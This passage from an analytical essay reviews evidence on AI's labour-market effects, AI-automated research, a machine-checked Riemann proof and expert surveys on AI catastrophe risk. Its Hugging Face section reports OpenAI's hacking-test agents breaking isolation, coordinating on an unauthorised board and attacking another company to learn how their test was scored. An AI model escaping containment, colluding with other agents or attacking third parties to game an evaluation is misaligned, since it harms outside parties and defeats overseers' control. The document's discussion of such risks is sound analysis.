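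Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have been hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and base pay has hardly diverged (the records leave out bonuses and shares). Judging by Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI instead of working alongside it. This is the best reason to suspect AI, because there is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates, for example, would affect those occupations in particular.

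The same records show no widespread job losses, let alone the collapse of office work that some executives have predicted. Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

ADP's customers are also larger than the average American firm, and the gap looks much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by about 13 percent in the payroll data. In the Census Bureau's survey it fell behind by about 2 percent, which could easily be chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 percent. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights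 its survey, but the 19 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

### Remote work and other explanations

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, report a correlation of 0.77 between rankings of jobs by how much AI can help and by how easily they can be done remotely, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Remote work gives employers a separate reason to avoid beginners, who need supervision and learn a lot from the people sitting near them.

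Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, up to 2025. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When both are included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Employers that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors afterwards.

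The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* finds that recent graduates were already losing ground to other workers before the pandemic.

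Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The estimates below are for workers aged 22 to 25 and compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
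| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points, on the edge of what chance could explain |
| All three | 8 points, which could be chance |

Adjusting for remote work makes little difference, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found an effect of AI when they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data, since Brynjolfsson's team used payrolls while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. Adjusting for education matters more, but it is unclear how to interpret the result. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, in which case estimates that don't adjust for education overstate AI's effect. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

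The pandemic also raised young people's employment in exposed occupations, by about 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. A return to normal would explain the first 13 points of that fall and should have ended by late 2022. The decline continued for more than three years after that, so something lasting, such as AI or remote work, is probably holding back young office workers.

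Remote work and AI may both help explain the decline in junior hiring. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs up into routine, machine-readable tasks. On that view, remote work began the decline and AI can continue it. AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job, but the evidence is consistent with either a small effect or a fairly large one.

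### A slow start or a small effect?

The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, which does not suggest mass job losses. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank, while the number of people with jobs barely changed. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million, down from 7.8 million a year earlier. International Business Times' *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force, everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by about 1.04 million over the same year. Economists attribute the shrinkage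 to retirements and tighter immigration rather than AI.

Recent graduates are doing somewhat worse. In July, Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) discussed figures that put their unemployment rate at a little over 5 percent, and the gap between them and older graduates seems to be widening. But Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that the job market is weak for young workers in general.

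Businesses have taken up AI quickly, though most still don't use it. When the Census Bureau first asked, in September 2023, 3.7 percent of American firms reported using AI. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited a share of 22 percent, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question in between, so some of the rise since 2023 comes from the new wording. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or just lets staff draft letters with a chatbot.

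Statistics like these can't yet show whether AI will have a small effect on jobs or a large one that has started slowly. If AI had so far eliminated 1 percent of American jobs, or about 1.6 million, the data up to now would look the same whether the total loss eventually reached 2 percent or 50 percent. A loss of 1 percent would also be hard to detect. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT came out, it is about 33,000 jobs a month, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its estimate for September alone by 57,000.

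Early figures can also overstate lasting job losses, because losses tend to show up before the new jobs that a technology creates. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) addresses this problem. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so rising wages wouldn't rule out a later collapse.

The change in the gap over time is more informative than its size. If AI were starting to replace people on a large scale, the shortfall among young workers should grow faster as the models improve, and spread to older workers. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, having grown by nearly half a point a month since ChatGPT's release. Since then it has grown by a little over a third of a point a month. The gap is still growing, but not faster, and it hasn't spread to experienced workers. Hiring may lag behind the technology by a year or two, in which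 case the effect should start to appear in the figures for 2027.

### Who gains from AI

Experience seems to help workers. In the payroll data, employment of people in their forties grew faster in occupations where workers mostly use AI as a helper. But in an experiment at a customer-support firm, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 15 percent on average and helped the least experienced staff most. Both results can be right, because the assistant helps beginners who already have the job but may also let the firm manage with fewer beginners.

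Access to AI alone doesn't decide who gains from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted American states by how heavily people there use Claude. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell most in the states with the highest use, by about 19 percent. Those states differ from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. But it is a problem for Osborne's sales pitch, because a country can adopt AI early and become richer while some of its people are left behind.

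AI use varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. The gap grew by almost a percentage point, while people in the North remained about 1.75 times as likely to use AI. Microsoft, which sells AI, calls this a widening divide, but use could equally be growing at the same rate in both groups from different starting points.

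AI use is a poor measure of how much people gain from it, because a student in Lagos with a free chatbot counts the same as a bank in London that has automated its back office. It is also too early to observe the permanent split that Hunter-Torricke predicts.

### Decisions that people can't get reversed

Governments have automated decisions badly even without advanced AI. From 2015, Australia's government used a simple program, later known as Robodebt, to compare welfare recipients' reported earnings with an average of their annual income. The government sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for money that many of them didn't owe, and left them to prove the program wrong. Harari fears something similar from the bank that can't explain why it turned down a loan.

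But people did get it reversed. In 2019 the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful. It later repaid the money, and a public inquiry followed. Getting the method reversed took about four years and depended on lawyers, judges and journalists who could understand the calculation, which was an ordinary average. A decision by a large language model would be harder to examine in court.

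Nobody regularly measures this kind of influence, so there is no trend to report. The share of American output that goes to workers has slowly fallen since about 2000, which is consistent with the argument about influence. But the decline began about two decades before chatbots became common, and economists have several other explanations for it.

### AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement should appear first inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development is automated. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Work counts as led by Claude when it reaches a level Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise.

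The rise is striking, but the figure is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect helping to grade itself, and outsiders can't inspect the work. Any such share also depends on how one weighs different kinds of work, such as a thousand small code fixes against one new training method.

Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it is far from a closed loop. If Claude did its part instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about a third faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The actual speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, since supervision takes time. The increase from February matters more than the level, but people probably handed over the easiest work first.

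An independent test produced less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

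Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since. People who have already answered a question may also judge a different answer harshly. Still, the result fits Anthropic's index better than it first appears to, because agents that can build and run experiments could take over a quarter of a company's work while people still decide which experiments are worth running and how to interpret the results.

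### The Riemann proof

The proof that Alpöge and Claude announced on 20 November is now much better supported than the first reports suggested. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that it is correct.

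Their check had four parts. Mathlib, a shared library of computer-checked mathematics, already contained an expert-reviewed statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge couldn't have proved something easier under the same name. Dozens of people ran his code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem in his code matched the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this last part matters because Lean has had bugs, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in several independently written checkers.

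The certificate covers the classical hypothesis of 1859, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, then two years for mathematicians to come to accept the result, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As of December, no complete human-readable account exists, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody fully understands the proof yet.

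Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on the fact that Alpöge works for Anthropic or that he published the day after the company listed its shares. The main evidence for how much of the work Claude did is his own account. He says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. By that account, Claude was a very strong collaborator, but it was working with an expert who knew which approach was promising.

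The speed may be the most telling part. In August Anthropic had published a smaller result on the same problem and said it didn't expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof, but a proof came three months later. Even the developer was surprised, which is a reason to distrust forecasts of what AI can't do soon.

Together, the proof and the test by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI is strongest where a machine can check the answer. A system can try thousands of arguments if a checker automatically rejects the bad ones. Some AI research can be checked this way, such as making a program run faster, but choosing a good question or deciding whether an experiment shows what it seems to show can't.

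The proof is also a mild example of people relying on something they can't follow. It is mild because the core of the checker is a small program that people can read. Most of the decisions Harari worries about, such as who gets a loan, have no comparable checker.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence so far about control of AI is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks and had meant to keep them isolated.

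METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the purpose seems to have been more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

That detail matters for the arguments about loss of control because nobody had to give the agents a hostile aim. They broke into another company as a means of doing well on a test, which resembles the harmful subgoals Hinton describes. The attack also shows that agents can cooperate on something their developer never asked for, and that the developer may be slow to notice. It took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't conclude until the 20th that its own agents were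 probably responsible.

This incident supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI had set these agents to work on hacking, so they were far more likely to attack something than an agent that books flights. The isolation was also evidently faulty. No public count exists of similar tests that ended without trouble, so nobody can calculate how often such incidents happen.

The agents' attack was aimed at getting information about a test, not at people in general, and OpenAI contained them once it knew what had happened. To take power from humanity, a system would need, among other things, aims that last beyond a single task and the ability to survive a determined attempt to shut it down. The attack is evidence for the first steps of the argument, that capable systems can pursue goals in ways nobody intended and get past weak barriers. It provides little evidence about whether they could get past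 strong ones. An agent that kept copying itself to new computers after its developer had tried to stop it would be much more worrying, even if it did less damage.

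## What surveys of experts and forecasters show

People can read the attack on Hugging Face in more than one way, and company heads aren't the only ones qualified to judge it. Thousands of researchers and practised forecasters have estimated how likely AI is to end in disaster, and most of them stand to gain far less from frontier AI than Amodei or Altman. In the best-known survey of researchers, about half put the chance at 10 percent or more, so an executive who says 10 percent is not out of line with expert opinion.

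### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. The survey is the fourth in a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

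The survey uses "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked some researchers when this would become possible, and others when machines would be able to perform every occupation. The dates below are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of the worst outcome |
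|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | About 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, described the worst outcome as "extremely bad". For the later rounds, the last column uses a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." That wording covers both extinction, which is the extreme case of losing control, and a permanent loss of influence that people survive.

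The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. The mean rose only from about 16 to 18 percent. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1, 5 and 10, so the median can rise from 5 to 10 when a fairly small number of them become more worried.

Optimism and pessimism overlap among the researchers. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of something extremely bad. Most of the pessimists also saw at least a 5 percent chance of something extremely good.

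Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, so their answers can't reflect Amodei's and Hubinger's statements of September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much the wording matters

In the 2024 round, the date for every occupation is 56 years later than for every task. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that respondents asked about occupations had to consider particular ones first, such as surgeon, and probably noticed more obstacles. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

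The gap between 2042 and 2098 matters for policy because someone starting work today would be in mid-career at the first date and probably dead by the second. A minister could use the same survey to justify retraining workers now or leaving the problem to the next generation.

Wording also affects the estimates of disaster. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), different researchers received different versions of the question.

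| What the 2023 respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The last version covers only some of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of the second. The group's estimate was higher anyway, presumably because a concrete cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The two versions mostly went to different people, so the group's estimates were inconsistent even though each person's answers may have been consistent.

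Scher and colleagues cite the survey to support their claim of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a serious threat. They use the first version, for which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 62 percent gave less. They could have used the last version, for which 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence exists. He has a point about that assumption, because a researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster if such machines arrive, and a 50 percent chance that they arrive this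 century, thinks the chance of that disaster this century is 5 percent.

Grace answers the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she notes that four different questions about extinction-level outcomes gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. So the result doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But all four questions bring up extinction, so they don't measure how many researchers would have raised it unprompted.

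A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes the answers as "a very different story" from the headlines about doom. The two surveys can be reconciled, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey also thought misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

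A small poll from October 2026 gives a similar picture. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the trade publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and nearly 40 percent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society, and almost half expected its long-term effect to be good. Even if Cybernews chose the researchers at random, chance could shift these percentages by about nine points either way.

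Wording matters just as much for smaller disasters. Saeri (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, reading one another's reasons in between. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. Because this definition is so broad, the result sounds much worse than anything from AI Impacts. A bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, and Amodei's botnet would count as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

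### Median and mean

Reporting the mean instead of the median can nearly double the headline figure. Suppose five researchers put the chance of disaster at 0, 1, 10, 25 and 60 percent. The median is 10 percent and the mean is a little over 19, roughly as in the 2024 survey. If the most worried researcher raised his estimate from 60 to 100 percent, the mean would rise to about 27 and the median would stay the same.

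The median is the estimate of a researcher in the middle of the field. The mean is the better guide for someone who has no idea which researchers to believe, because it gives weight to the possibility that the worried ones are right. Both figures summarize researchers' opinions and do not measure the actual chance that AI will destroy humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* treats the median as that actual chance and leaves out disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. The article does quote the researchers who ran the survey, who warn that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

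### Who answers, and who doesn't

People who think a lot about advanced AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives the example of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The conference attendees were the most likely to reply, and they generally expected human-level AI sooner than the other respondents did.

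AI Impacts avoids some of this problem by inviting everyone who published at the chosen venues, but nine out of ten didn't answer in 2024. Of the 1,489 people who answered a version of the extinction question, 51 percent, or about 760, gave at least a 10 percent chance. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4 percent, if everyone else would have given a lower chance, to about 96 percent, if everyone else would have given at least 10 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone aren't enough to rule them out.

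Paying participants helps because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to reply. A reader quoted in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 round, worked out that AI Impacts had paid participants about $138,000. The reader suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each $100. This is a good idea, since 2,000 replies from 4,000 people would represent the field better than 2,000 replies from 20,000.

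The people missing from the survey could bias its result in either direction. Dietterich's refusal suggests that some sceptics stay away. But the survey team thinks it probably includes too few people from frontier developers, which have been publishing less at the venues used to build the mailing list. Some of those employees are very worried.

Nobody has yet compared the views of frontier companies' employees and academics well. Saeri's panel had 102 members from universities and only nine from frontier companies, so one employee's answer would move the company result by 11 percentage points. The employees' letter of July 2026 has far more names and shows that worry is common inside the companies. But because it includes only people who chose to sign, it can't establish whether worry is more common there than in universities.

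### Specialists and superforecasters

Knowing how AI works is different from being good at predicting events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 specialists in AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They worked alone at first and then in teams, and spent about four months reading and criticising one another's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for both persuasive reasoning and accuracy.

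Four months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the AI specialists and the superforecasters. In their final forecasts, the median specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. IDM says the tournament put the chance of extinction "near 3 per cent", but that is the specialists' figure, about eight times the superforecasters'.

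Each group had a reasonable explanation for the other's mistake. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career studying its dangers, so the specialists may have been alarmed before they became specialists. The superforecasters had practised on questions about elections and wars, where it is usually right to assume that little will change, but that assumption could be wrong for something new. The Institute later found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters may therefore have been too confident about the rest of their forecast, although their error about mathematics doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

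In a smaller follow-up, the Institute spent eight weeks exploring why 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent, and the two groups again barely converged. They were much closer on a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at roughly 40 percent and the sceptics at roughly 30 percent. Many of the sceptics apparently agreed that AI could go very badly, but expected it to take much longer.

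The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of April and May 2026, which asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. For this question, AGI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that this agreement would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, so the two groups no longer differ much, at least on timing. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent).

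The panel also considered an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Bloomberg, in an article published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Bloomberg*, calls the Institute's polling the best attempt it knows of to forecast such things. It concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

### What the users of AI expect

Business executives expect AI to affect jobs much less than some AI vendors do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected a 0.5 percent increase. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity so far.

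These executives know their own payrolls, an advantage they have over Amodei, who predicts that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear. But they used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average, and may know little about what it will be able to do in 2029. They also answered only for their own firms, so their figures leave out jobs lost when a rival that uses AI drives a firm out of business, and jobs created at firms that don't exist yet.

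Another survey asked economists, technology workers and professional forecasters about the wider economy. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that they expect large advances in AI by 2030. In the fastest scenarios, economic growth could reach levels last seen around the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would be working or looking for work. The economic models of redundancy allow for high growth and lower participation at the same time.

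### Are the executives unusual?

Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1 percent or less. Another quarter put it at 25 percent or more, with some as high as 100 percent.

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent therefore runs from the middle of the survey's answers to the start of the most worried quarter. Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are within the same range, and Turner's one in three is above it. Hubinger's figure is more pessimistic than the same figure would be in the survey, because it covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey question had no deadline. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his deadline as "this decade", but the article says "within the next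 decade", which allows more than twice as long.

So Amodei's estimate is not unusual among published AI researchers. Many people who don't sell Claude agree with it, which is a reason to doubt that he made it up to sell Claude. But his estimate is far higher than the superforecasters' estimates in 2022. Hundreds of researchers in the survey agree with LeCun and Ng that the danger is very small.

Hanania concludes that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts "can't agree on anything". He exaggerates a little, since most of them agree that the chance isn't negligible. One of his readers argues, much as Bengio does, that a 2 percent chance would justify much the same policies as a 17 percent chance.

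### Why agreement isn't proof

A survey can show how many people hold a belief, but whether that number is evidence for the belief depends on whether they formed it independently. A thousand engineers who all read the same report on a bridge know little more than its author, but they would know much more if each had inspected a different part. Researchers who worry about AI have often read the same few books and essays, and in 2023 they had all just seen ChatGPT, which may be why the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer from one survey to the next.

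Statisticians have a formula for this. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical, then

number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ were only 0.1, the 1,489 answers to the extinction question would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and asking another 10,000 people would hardly help. Nobody knows the value of ρ, but it is unlikely to be zero. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Both groups attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so something other than the technical evidence must have influenced at least one of them.

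With no past extinctions to count, forecasters also can't check their estimates the way a weather forecaster can by counting how often it rained on days with a 10 percent chance. Waiting wouldn't help much. Suppose one person gives a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1 percent. If humanity survives, which the first thought 90 percent likely and the second 99 percent, the odds shift in the second person's favour by a factor of only 1.1. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be able to compare the forecasts. Testing these people's judgement therefore means checking their predictions about smaller, earlier events.

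## How earlier predictions by AI executives turned out

Executives have made many predictions about smaller events, and some of the deadlines have passed. These predictions are easy to judge unfairly, because once the outcome is known, a critic can choose the strictest reading and the speaker can choose the loosest.

### How to score a prediction

To avoid this, a judge should write down the exact claim, the deadline and the resolution criterion before looking at what happened. If the speaker gave a probability, p, the judge can then calculate a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, o (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't):

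Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

Taylor's yearly list, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes one forecast that can be scored this way. In 2024 someone posting as Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, in 2025. None did, so his score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. A sceptic who had said 5 percent would have scored 0.0025.

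Alpöge and Claude announced their proof less than eleven months after that deadline. It doesn't change either score, because it came too late and from another company's model, but it may well have surprised the sceptic more than it surprised McLau. A Brier score rewards getting the deadline right. A single score also depends on luck, since someone who says 60 percent should expect to be wrong four times in ten, so judging a forecaster fairly takes dozens of predictions.

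Executives rarely make even one prediction that can be scored with a formula. They say that AI "could" do something, which no outcome can contradict, or that it "probably" will, which might mean 55 percent or 90. They also leave terms such as "smarter" undefined. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an old expert survey that had a clear list of milestones, and still found it "hard and subjective" to decide when AI had first achieved each one. For most executives' predictions, a judge can only quote the words and compare them with events.

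### Amodei on who writes the code

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", which put the deadline at September 2025. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, his prediction was far too high. The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI had written 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies put to use. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but nobody seems to have argued that the true figure was near 90 percent.

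The most generous reading of Amodei's prediction is that he meant Anthropic's own code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined that reading a little over seven months after he spoke. Redwood thought AI was writing about half of the lines that staff merged into shared code, and about 90 percent on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the company's total closer to 90 percent. Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all its code, Amodei said "on many teams", but not uniformly.

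Redwood also estimated the probability that his prediction implied. If "three to six months" meant a median estimate of 4.5 months, he was giving about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, though that figure is Redwood's inference and not one he stated. His Brier score would be 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than a 50 percent forecast would have scored.

The share of code written by AI did keep rising. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool, said that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*). Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May, 14 months after the prediction. So even at Anthropic, reaching 90 percent probably took more than twice the longest time Amodei had predicted. Redwood's revised guess of 9 to 15 months may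 also have been slightly early. But Anthropic puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits, so anyone who had expected little change was further off than Amodei.

Taylor marks the prediction false partly because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure. That's a little harsh, since lines are the obvious way to measure 90 percent of code, but she is right that line counts are a poor measure of progress. Possible reasons, according to METR (2026), include that AI uses twice as many lines as a person for the same function and that staff are producing a lot of minor code nobody would have bothered to write before. METR notes that Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research "well short of" twofold when it released its Mythos model.

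### Office jobs and office tasks

Two months after the code prediction, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's best-known warning about work. In Axios's paraphrase, AI could wipe out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20 percent in the next one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030.

The early end of that range has passed, and American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people use Claude to automate than among other workers, although firms were hiring fewer young people in those occupations.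 He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027.

That rules out the fast version of Amodei's warning, but the slow version could still come true. It would require unemployment to rise by six points in three and a half years. During the financial crisis, unemployment rose from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years.

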